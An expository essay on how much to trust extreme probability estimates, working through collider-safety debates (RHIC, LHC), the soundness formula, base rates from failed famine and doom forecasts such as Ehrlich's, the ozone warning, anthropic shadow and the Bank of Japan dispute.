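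The reviewers also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years. Iron nuclei have struck iron there about 10²⁸ times, though mostly at lower energies than RHIC's. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Because the Moon has survived, the chance that any one collision starts a disaster must be tiny.

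Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a possible gap in this argument. A strangelet created by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it stopped. In RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and survive. They therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and later cause the stars to explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of a slow strangelet to about 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. At RHIC's planned collision rate, that limit implied a risk of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 1 in 500 million.

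### What the critics found

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looked for assumptions that could fail. The Moon limits assume that collisions involving iron are a good model for collisions between gold nuclei. If only nuclei as heavy as gold count, the Moon gives no useful limit. The limit from exploding stars fails if strangelets decay after, say, a year, long enough to destroy the Earth but too short to reach a star. Over ten years, the limit from the stars was 1 in 50 million, and Kent pointed out that anyone relying on it had to be at least that sure of every assumption behind it.

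Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that this did not follow, because if the annual risk were as high as their limit allowed, running the machine for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population. For 6 billion people, a 1 in 50 million risk of everyone dying is an expected loss of 120 lives, and he doubted that any government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The RHIC reviewers had first written that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". At that level, the expected loss is 600,000 lives. They removed the phrase after Kent's criticism.

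Even the evidence from the Moon was weaker than it appeared. The reviewers' limits correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have produced, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. Kent noted that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving at that level of risk. Its survival is therefore only 2.7 times as likely with no risk as with a risk at the limit.

Kent stressed that these figures were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that sufficiently unlikely assumptions would make the limits useless, but replied that those assumptions would not make a disaster more likely. They considered the theoretical arguments strong enough without the limits.

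### The soundness formula

By 2008 public concern had moved to the possibility that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that at a conference the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should adopt a figure like that as their own credence. A calculation gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

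P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

P(X|A) is the report's figure for the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. P(¬A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(X|¬A) is the chance of disaster if it does. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a flaw.

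Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that someone who is 99% sure an argument is sound can let it reduce a probability by at most a factor of 100, even if the argument gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

Allowing for error nearly always raises a probability as small as one in a billion. A flaw could also mean that the reported figure is too high, but the correct figure could then be only slightly lower. Moderate forecasts barely change. In Ord and colleagues' illustration, the same allowance that doubles a probability of 0.001% raises one of 10% only to 10.001%.

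### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers as rough evidence of P(¬A), the probability that an argument is mistaken. Cokol and colleagues estimated in 2007 that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, and that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the share of papers with serious flaws.

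"Probing the Improbable" divides arguments into three parts that can fail: the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculations. Theory failed in the nineteenth century, when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. Calculation errors are common too. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drugs they give, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding or copying.

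The collider debate has had errors of its own. Kent's 2003 paper misstated one of the RHIC limits by a factor of two, and he corrected it 12 years later. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a more serious flaw. The safety argument counted the Earth's survival as evidence, but observers always find that their own planet has survived, however often other planets are destroyed.

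These rates are a loose guide to how often a conclusion is wrong, because many errors don't change the conclusion. Kent's error, for example, did not affect his case. After correcting for their own objection, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year, a stricter limit than the one from exploding stars. But long arguments have many steps that could be wrong. Ord and colleagues count about 30 in the argument from exploding stars. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is over a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

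The Space Shuttle flew often enough to test an extreme estimate. After the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating it, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses would have been 39% if the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

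A small allowance for error would not have made the managers' figure accurate. A manager who gave his argument a 99% chance of being sound, and fell back on 1 in 100 otherwise, would have put the risk at about 1 in 9,000, which is still more than 100 times too low. He needed to doubt the argument much more than that. The Shuttle is a single case, famous because it went wrong, so it can't show how often engineers' extreme estimates fail. It does show that rough judgments can be better than precise ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the *Challenger* decision with decisions about AI and points out that nobody had large statistical trials to draw on.

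### Where the fallback comes from

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues started from the risk that a society might accept. If it would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives out of 6.5 billion, the probability of disaster has to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw then has to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument that established this, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

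The main question is how dangerous the collider would be if the safety argument failed, and the formula can't answer it. Jaffe and colleagues' reply to Kent is a claim about this fallback probability, since a flaw in the evidence from the Moon would not cause the collider to produce strangelets. If their four conditions were independent and each had a 1 in 20 chance of being true, the fallback probability would be 1 in 160,000, far below 0.15%. But the conditions depend on overlapping physics, so one misunderstanding could make several of them true at once. Ord and colleagues think we have very little idea what the fallback probability should be.

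The fallback probability often comes from a base rate. Alexander imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. If the model is broken, a person who knows nothing else should return to 50%, but someone who knows that about 90% of incumbents in the US Congress win should return to 90%. The fallback therefore depends on the choice of reference class, which can be difficult, as it was with the famine forecasts of the 1960s.

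Ord and colleagues apply the method to their own paper. A reader who gives their argument only a 10% chance of being right, and would otherwise take safety reports at face value, should still raise a reported probability of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

### Applying the formula to near-certain disaster

The formula limits forecasts near 100% in the same way. Suppose the dam specialist's argument gives a 99% chance of a burst if it is sound, there is an 80% chance that it is sound, and the chance of a burst is 20% if it isn't. Then

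P(X) = 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.832.

Her forecast falls to about 83%, and her odds fall from 99:1 to about 5:1. Even if her argument implied that the dam was certain to burst, her forecast would rise only to 84%, because the argument could still be flawed. A 20% chance of a flaw is not especially high for a disputed forecast, given that 16% of the forecasts made with certainty in the Good Judgment Project were wrong.

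The table shows her overall forecast for different fallbacks when the argument itself says 99%.

| Chance the argument is sound | Fallback 5% | Fallback 20% | Fallback 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 89.6% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| 80% | 80.2% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 59.5% | 94.5% |

An engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% has to make the same correction. If his argument has a 90% chance of being sound, and one in ten comparable dams fails, his forecast should rise to 1.1%, about 11 times his original estimate.

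Outside critics matter here mainly as evidence about whether the argument is sound. Suppose the specialist is initially 95% sure that it is and would forecast 20% if it were flawed, so her overall forecast is 95%. Suppose competent engineers reject 90% of flawed arguments and 30% of sound ones. One rejection then divides the odds that her argument is sound by three, which lowers the probability that it is sound to 86% and her forecast to 88%. If the dozen engineers' rejections are worth two independent ones, her forecast falls to 74%. This applies even if she doesn't know where any flaw is, just as Ana didn't have to find her mistake in the restaurant bill.

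The engineers can't bring her estimate below 20% just by rejecting the argument, however many of them do so, because even proof that it is worthless would leave her with her fallback. To bring her down to their 5%, they have to give her evidence that this dam is sound or persuade her that dams like it rarely fail. A critic can also challenge an argument without making a case about the outcome, as Kent did when he attacked the collider limits without predicting a disaster.

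### When ordinary evidence is very strong

Very high odds are sometimes justified. In *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Before he speaks, the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best one to a million. Afterward, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that the name is on his driving licence. His few words therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. The specialist would need a ratio of only 891 to go from one in ten to 99%.

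Xu's example shows that a low base rate does not make a high forecast unreasonable, but it gives less support for moving from 99% to 99.99%. In a reply reproduced on Xu's page, Marcello Herreshoff argues that strong evidence makes an improbable claim likely much more often than it makes a likely claim almost certain. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, inspecting a licence cannot make anyone more than 99.9% sure of its holder's name. Greater confidence requires a different kind of evidence, such as a call to Xu's mother.

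People also know from long experience that few strangers lie about their names, but they have no comparable experience with novel arguments about unprecedented disasters.

### Several arguments instead of one

Independent arguments raise the limit on confidence, because a disaster then requires all of them to fail. The safety case for the LHC used this method. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) began with the standard view that any microscopic black hole would evaporate almost instantly, then supposed that this was wrong. Stable black holes would usually start with an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth or the Sun without destroying either. Only black holes that lost their charge could be a new danger, and the process that would remove it depends on the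 same quantum principles as evaporation.

Giddings and Mangano next supposed that stable, uncharged black holes existed anyway. How fast these would grow depends on the size of hypothetical extra dimensions of space. In some scenarios, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's lifetime to noticeably damage the Earth. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would have quickly consumed the dense stars called white dwarfs, but astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

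If the arguments from evaporation, charge and white dwarfs each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. But the evaporation and charge-loss arguments share quantum principles, so a mistake about those principles could defeat both. If those two always failed together, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 10,000. The safety case also has to be made again for more powerful colliders. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) does this for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

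The dam specialist could use the same method. Suppose she has two independent arguments, each with an 80% chance of being sound, and either one, if sound, would justify a forecast of 99%. The chance that both are flawed is 4%. If she would fall back to 20% in that case, her forecast rises from 83% with one argument to 96% with two. A third such argument raises it to 98%. But if all her arguments use the same geological survey, and there is a 10% chance that the survey is badly wrong, adding more arguments cannot raise her forecast above about 91%.

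### Lotteries and other long lists

Fixed limits on confidence, such as never going above 99.9% or below 0.1%, are some people's response to human error, but they can't work when there are many mutually exclusive possibilities. If each ticket in a billion-ticket lottery with one winner had at least a 0.1% chance, the probabilities would add up to at least a million instead of 1. Ord and colleagues accept the point, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run lotteries if they couldn't predict probabilities below one in a million.

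The soundness formula handles lotteries correctly. Alexander considers a rigged draw, but Bob's chance is still one in a billion unless there is some reason to think it is rigged for him. The fallback therefore equals the original figure, and the correction changes nothing. Alexander's exception is that the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the prize a billion ways. If the chance of that is more than one in a billion, it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning.

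Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that the formula wouldn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they say that with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.

A forecaster can misuse the lottery reply by treating something as a random draw when it isn't. Alexander quotes a creationist who calculated that the odds against the parts of a living cell coming together by chance were 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to 1, and took these as the odds that God had created it. The arithmetic may be right, but evolution doesn't assemble cells in a single random draw. Similarly, if the specialist lists a thousand ways for the dam to fail and one way for it to stand, she can't conclude that failure has a 99.9% chance without a reason to think the items are about equally likely.

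### When an extreme credence survives

For a specialist to forecast a 99% chance that a dam will burst, the chance that her argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that the dam holds if it is, can be at most 1%. Her fallback is the chance of a burst if the argument is flawed. With a fallback of 20%, she can allow at most a 1.25% chance of a flaw, even if a sound argument would make the burst certain. With a fallback of 95%, because nearly every comparable dam has burst, she can allow up to 20%, so she can be nearly certain of a burst with much less confidence in her own analysis.

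Otherwise she has to show that her argument almost never fails. A short, familiar kind of argument, such as checking that no diner's share exceeds the whole bill, can meet that standard, but a long and novel one rarely can without independent support. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having one team argue for danger while another tries to assess the risk objectively. They also suggest testing the theory's predictions about smaller, more frequent events, which for the dam could be leaks and minor rock slips.

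## The famine forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s: base rates for predicted catastrophe

A forecaster whose argument may be flawed needs a base rate to fall back on, but a disaster that has never happened doesn't have one. Critics of such forecasts often look instead at how many past predictions of disaster came true. A favourite example is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich said mass famine was unavoidable.

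### A forecast of mass starvation

Paul Ehrlich was an entomologist little known outside his field before he published *The Population Bomb*. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the book sold millions of copies and made him a celebrity. In the first edition, he wrote that famines would kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

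Ehrlich gave no probability, but a reader could fairly score a claim that nothing can prevent an outcome as a forecast above 95%. Elsewhere he was less sure, writing that the next nine years would "probably tell the story". In the revised edition of 1971, he changed the dates of the famines to the 1970s and 1980s. He expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to starve in each year of the 1970s, and many more later in the century.

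Ehrlich's argument began with birth and death rates. If a country has 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, its population grows by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. The populations of many poor countries were doubling in 20 to 35 years, so these countries would need twice as much food and twice as many roads and doctors just to maintain their standard of living. Ehrlich believed their food production was falling further behind each year, and he saw no sign that their birth rates would drop as those of industrial countries had.

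Down To Earth's sympathetic obituary, *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, points out that the forecast seemed at least plausible at the time. Famine in China had killed tens of millions of people less than ten years earlier. Someone looking for a base rate in 1968 could have counted large famines, which had been common, and concluded that another was likely. But predictions that population would outrun food had been failing since the English economist Thomas Malthus made his in 1798.

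### What happened to food and famine

The world death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 per 1,000 in 2023, according to a hostile obituary, Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). Life expectancy rose from 57 years to 73 over the same period. World population has grown from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, yet calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s.

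The improvement began before Ehrlich's deadline. Ten million extra deaths a year among about 4 billion people would have added 2.5 per 1,000 to the death rate. Instead, the rate fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90, according to an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*.

Famines have killed millions of people since 1968. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Real Population Bomb* says that none of them was caused by world food production falling behind population growth. The institute is an advocacy group, but the Cambridge Blog similarly attributes most famine to civil war and government policy.

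The UN keeps no official count of deaths from hunger, so the toll is open to some dispute. In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since the book appeared. That is about 5 to 7 million a year over four decades, well below the minimum he had forecast for the 1970s. Hunger was also killing people before 1968, so a steady toll would not be the surge he predicted.

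The forecast failed largely because plant breeders developed higher-yielding strains of the main crops, in what became known as the green revolution. Economists also faulted Ehrlich for ignoring prices. A shortage raises the price of food, which encourages farmers to grow more and buyers to use less.

### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon applied this reasoning to resources in general. He thought that when a resource ran short, people would find more of it, use it more efficiently or invent a substitute, so a growing population would not necessarily make it more expensive. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet.

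Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides imagined buying $200 worth of each. Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference if the basket cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if it cost less. Marketplace (2025) notes that world population rose by 800 million during the decade, but the prices of all five metals fell even before adjusting for inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost about 58% of its real value.

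Simon always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of these 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8%. When they reran it over 25-year periods, he would have won 59.5% of 84. The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

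These periods overlap, though. The bets starting in 1900 and 1901 share nine of their ten years, so the 99 periods contain only about ten separate decades. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time, so Ehrlich's majority is weak evidence that prices tend to rise. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won in five of the century's ten decades, and would also have won a single bet over the whole century.

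Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) re-examines the bet decade by decade. According to Marketplace, she found that the five prices changed little over the past century, although the economy grew enormously. That counts against Ehrlich's theory, which predicted a steep rise, but it also means that Simon's large win depended a good deal on the starting date.

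The environmental scientist Donella Meadows described a different objection: governments, cartels and speculators all move prices, which barely reflect physical scarcity until a resource has almost run out. On this view, Meadows wrote, Ehrlich should have bet on something physical, such as the quality of mined ore. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, which he refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare directly. *Truth Serum* reports that Simon would clearly have won on the measures he preferred, such as life expectancy and food supply.

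Simon's win in his bet with Ehrlich over metal prices should change an observer's view only a little. Suppose the basket of metals had a 50% chance of getting cheaper if Simon was right about scarcity, and a 25% chance if Ehrlich was. Simon's win would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would lower an observer's confidence in Ehrlich's theory from 90% to 82%. The world death rate was much stronger evidence about the famine forecast, because the forecast was about deaths rather than metal prices.

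### From 0 in 50 to a probability

Suppose a critic lists 50 confident predictions of catastrophe, including Ehrlich's, and none came true. The success rate so far is zero, but giving the next prediction no chance at all would also be overconfident.

A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a less extreme answer. After s successes in n trials, it puts the probability of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 0 successes in 50 trials, that is 1/52, or 1.9%.

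Laplace's rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, so seeing them makes high rates much less plausible and low rates more so. The average rate is then

∫p(1 − p)⁵⁰dp / ∫(1 − p)⁵⁰dp = [1/(51 × 52)] / [1/51] = 1/52,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

A probability of 1/52 is odds of 1 to 51, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. To move from 1/52 to 95%, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 51 = 969, or about 30 decibans. Reaching 50% takes a ratio of only 51.

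The rule treats the 50 predictions as independent, but many doom predictions share a theory. Malthus, two bestsellers from 1948 and Ehrlich all argued that population would outrun resources, so their failures are closer to one failure than to four. The table shows the rule's results if the 50 predictions count as fewer independent ones.

| Independent failures | Laplace's estimate for the next prediction | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% |
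|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9% | 969 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 209 |
| 5 | 14% | 114 |
| 0 | 50% | 19 |

The last row shows a weakness of the rule. With no record, it gives any predicted catastrophe an even chance, because it initially treats a 90% success rate as no less plausible than a 1% rate. Few people would start with that assumption, and a critic who began with a lower expectation would put the chance below 1.9% after 50 failures.

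### How predictions get onto the list

The bigger problem is that the list comes from articles about failed forecasts. One in Reason says that in 1970 S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution predicted the extinction of 75–80% of animal species by 1995. Another, from the Hoover Institution, quotes a forecast that the world would be 11 degrees colder by 2000. Both forecasts failed badly.

Suppose experts issued 60 serious warnings and ten came true. If a critic lists only the 50 failures, a reader who applies Laplace's rule to the list will estimate a 1.9% chance that the next warning comes true, when the actual success rate was 17%. When a warning comes true, people also tend to remember the disaster rather than the warning. To avoid this bias, the critic would have to choose the sample before checking outcomes, for example by taking every forecast of disaster published in one journal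 in 1970.

The sample should also include only confident predictions. Reason's list has the biologist Norman Myers's 1979 suggestion that the world "could" lose a quarter of all species by 2000. Someone who gave this a 20% chance could have written the same sentence, so we would learn little from the prediction's failure about forecasts made with 95% confidence.

### Which class a new danger belongs to

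Even a perfect list of doom predictions may be the wrong reference class. For example, some people claim that AI systems more capable than people will wipe out humanity. A critic could count this as one more prediction of doom, or could count AI as a new technology and point out that no technology so far has come close to killing everyone. Supporters of the claim prefer to compare AI with a species that meets less capable competitors. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human, for example, disappeared after our own species spread.

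Each choice assumes part of what the two sides dispute. Calling AI a technology suggests that it will remain a tool, while comparing it to a species suggests that it will compete with people for what they need. Calling the claim a doom prediction ignores its content.

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can take a weighted average of them. Suppose she estimates the probability of catastrophe at 2% from the record of doom predictions, 0.1% from technologies, and 80% from displaced species. If she gives the first two a weight of 45% each and displaced species only 10%, she gets 8.9%, nearly all of it from the comparison with species. The likelihood ratio she needs to reach 95% drops from 969 to about 190. A critic who wants to keep her prior at 1/52 therefore has to persuade her that the comparison with species is almost worthless. He can't do that by listing more failed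 prophecies, because the dispute is about what AI systems are like.

### Did the warnings prevent the disaster?

Some predicted catastrophes don't happen because people act on the warning. Ehrlich conceded that he had underestimated the green revolution. But according to a summary on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, he also credited falling birth rates with helping to avert serious famine.

Lower birth rates can't have done much to prevent the famines predicted for the 1970s. If world population had grown by 1.5% a year through the decade instead of 2%, there would have been about 5% fewer people to feed by the end of it. Ehrlich had also ruled out this excuse in advance when he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve whatever emergency programmes anyone began.

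Other forecasters predict disaster only if people don't act. If people then act, the fairest way to score the forecast is as neither a success nor a failure, like a bet that both sides call off. Scoring forecasts this way might remove several entries from the critic's list, but it is unlikely to remove all 50. If every warning had been correct, and each had a 90% chance of prompting people to prevent the disaster, there would be only a 0.5% chance that none of the 50 disasters happened.

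### A warning that proved right

In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had found chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators, in the air over the Atlantic. They wrote that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". A year later, in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes*, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would rise to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years.

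In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Large Losses of Total Ozone in Antarctica* that spring ozone over their research station had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland had not foreseen a hole over Antarctica, which depends on reactions on the surface of cloud particles, but they had correctly identified the gases and the danger. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of these gases.

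The ozone warning was an environmental warning from the same decade as the famine forecasts, and anyone who had dismissed it by pointing to Ehrlich would have been wrong. Such warnings are also hard to score. Because governments acted, the worst damage never came, so a critic who counts only completed catastrophes would have to list this one as another false alarm. If he counts it as a success alongside his 50 failures, Laplace's rule gives 2/53, or 3.8%. That one case halves the likelihood ratio needed to reach 95%, from 969 to about 485.

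### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so a list of extinction forecasts will contain no successes whether such forecasts are nearly always wrong or quite often right. Ehrlich can't use this as a defence, because he expected hundreds of millions of people to starve out of several billion, and the survivors could have recorded that he was right.

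In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom extended the idea from forecasts to the disasters themselves. They argued that counting past cases underestimates the risk of a potentially deadly event. Suppose 100 planets with life each have a 50% chance of a huge asteroid strike, and 50 are struck. All 50 that escape later have historians, but only five of those struck do. Only 9% of the 55 planets with historians then have a strike in their past, although the true rate was 50%.

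*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that estimates from the historical record are not biased by the fact that we could only observe a history we survived. The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects this effect, although its author says they are extremely uncertain.

One reason for doubt is that the historians' own existence is also evidence. Suppose they want to know whether their planet is dangerous, like those above, or safer, with only a 10% chance of a strike. Historians exist on 91 out of 100 safer planets and 55 out of 100 dangerous ones, so their existence favours a safer planet by a factor of 1.65. Of the planets with historians, 99% of the safer ones and 91% of the dangerous ones were never struck, so a clean record adds a factor of 1.09. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.8. An alien astronomer who was never in danger would calculate the same figure from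 watching one planet escape, because the chance of escape was 90% on a safer planet and 50% on a dangerous one.

The historians' use of the factor of 1.65 is disputed. Most planets probably can't support life, yet people don't treat their own existence on a habitable planet as evidence that habitable planets are common. If existence doesn't count as evidence, the historians can use only the factor of 1.09, and their clean record is almost worthless as evidence. A list of 50 failed extinction forecasts would be equally weak evidence against the next one. If existence does count, humanity's survival through all 50 is strong evidence that such forecasts are seldom right.

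The problem mostly doesn't apply to smaller disasters. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of such a war from the record is ordinary evidence that such wars are rare.

### Small yearly risks and long horizons

Many predictions can also fail even when the long-run danger is high. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster, using the same formula that gave the dam's yearly risk, 1 − (1 − f)^T.

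| Annual risk | In 10 years | In 25 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 22.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 72.3% | 99.4% |

Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how quickly risk builds up. If the risk is 1% a year, someone who averages the yearly risks will put the risk for the century at 1%, while someone who adds them up will overestimate it at 100%.

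Suppose a disaster has a 1% risk every year, and each January somebody confidently predicts it for that year. There is a 61% chance that the first 50 predictions will all fail. Critics would then be right to reject the 51st, even though the disaster would still have a 63% chance of happening in the next century.

Laplace's rule leads to a similar result without assuming a figure for the risk. After 50 years without a disaster, it gives a 51/151 chance that the next 100 years will also pass without one, and so a 66% chance of at least one disaster. Compounding a yearly risk of 1/52 would give 86%, which is too high because it ignores the possibility that the true risk is much lower. The answer depends heavily on when the count starts. After 10,000 years without a disaster, the same rule gives a risk of only 1% for the next century. Someone worried about a recent technology would count from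 its invention and get a much higher figure than someone who counted from the first cities.

Ehrlich's book mixed a safe long-run claim with a risky short-run one. He calculated that if population kept doubling every 35 years, there would be 60 million billion people in about 900 years, or roughly 100 for every square yard of the Earth's surface. He was right that growth had to stop at some point, but it didn't follow that famine would stop it in the 1970s. Compounding also assumes a constant rate, and population growth has slowed. More than half of all countries now have fertility below replacement level, and the UN expects world population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080. An annual risk of disaster can also fall or rise over time.

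### What failed alarms show about a new one

A record of failed catastrophe forecasts is most useful to people who can't judge the new argument for themselves, such as a government minister. If the forecasters who were wrong felt just as certain as those who were right, the minister learns almost nothing from another expert's certainty and should stay close to the base rate.

He can't be nearly certain from the record that the new alarm is false. If one confident prediction in 20 came true, there would still be an 8% chance of 50 failures in a row. As with the dam, a 5% chance would justify a modest precaution but not a drastic one, and acting on a false alarm can do great harm. Ehrlich wanted compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed. Demsas (2026) recalls in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments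 to help India with a coercive sterilisation campaign.

A forecaster who understands the new argument can learn more from why earlier ones failed than from how many did. Ehrlich allowed too little for how farmers, plant breeders and buyers would respond to a shortage, so she should check whether her own argument leaves out a similar response. The ozone warning didn't have this flaw, because nobody buys or sells the ozone layer. No price rose as it thinned, and manufacturers had little reason to change until governments stepped in. If her argument leaves out no such response, and her starting odds already reflect the failed alarms, a critic who brings up Ehrlich again gives her no reason to lower her forecast further.

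## The Bank of Japan dispute: when to trust one's own analysis over the prevailing view

Paul Ehrlich contradicted economists about scarcity, and events mostly matched the economists' view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, believed he had also contradicted economic experts, but correctly. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he says he recognised an enormous mistake by Japan's central bank despite having little background in economics. He uses the case to argue against a rule that would have required him to trust the bank.

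### Yudkowsky against the central bank

A central bank keeps money "too tight" when it creates too little of it. Total spending then grows too slowly, and because employers rarely cut wages, they produce less and hire fewer people. The economist Scott Sumner, whose blog Yudkowsky read, thought the Bank of Japan was making this mistake. Yudkowsky agreed and estimated that it had cost Japan trillions of dollars in lost growth.

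A friend, whom the book calls John, asked how he could know this. Japan had an ageing, shrinking population, relatively few women with jobs, and heavily regulated markets, any of which could explain its slow growth. John had also seen Yudkowsky endorse contrarian claims that turned out badly wrong, such as an unorthodox theory of obesity.

Less than a month later, in 2013, the bank set out to double the money supply under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda. According to the book, real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been falling but immediately grew by 2.3%. Yudkowsky took this as confirmation.

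### What happened to Japan's economy

Official statistics do not show that turnaround. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from a drop in the global recession a few years earlier. It grew by about 2% in 2013, but he saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. The bank also missed its 2% inflation target, with no substantial sustained rise in prices until at least 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but almost certainly because the government had raised a sales tax.

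Barnett objects that Yudkowsky presented the case as a proven success. He does not say the bank was wrong to create more money, and he knows of no strong disagreement between himself and Sumner on monetary policy.

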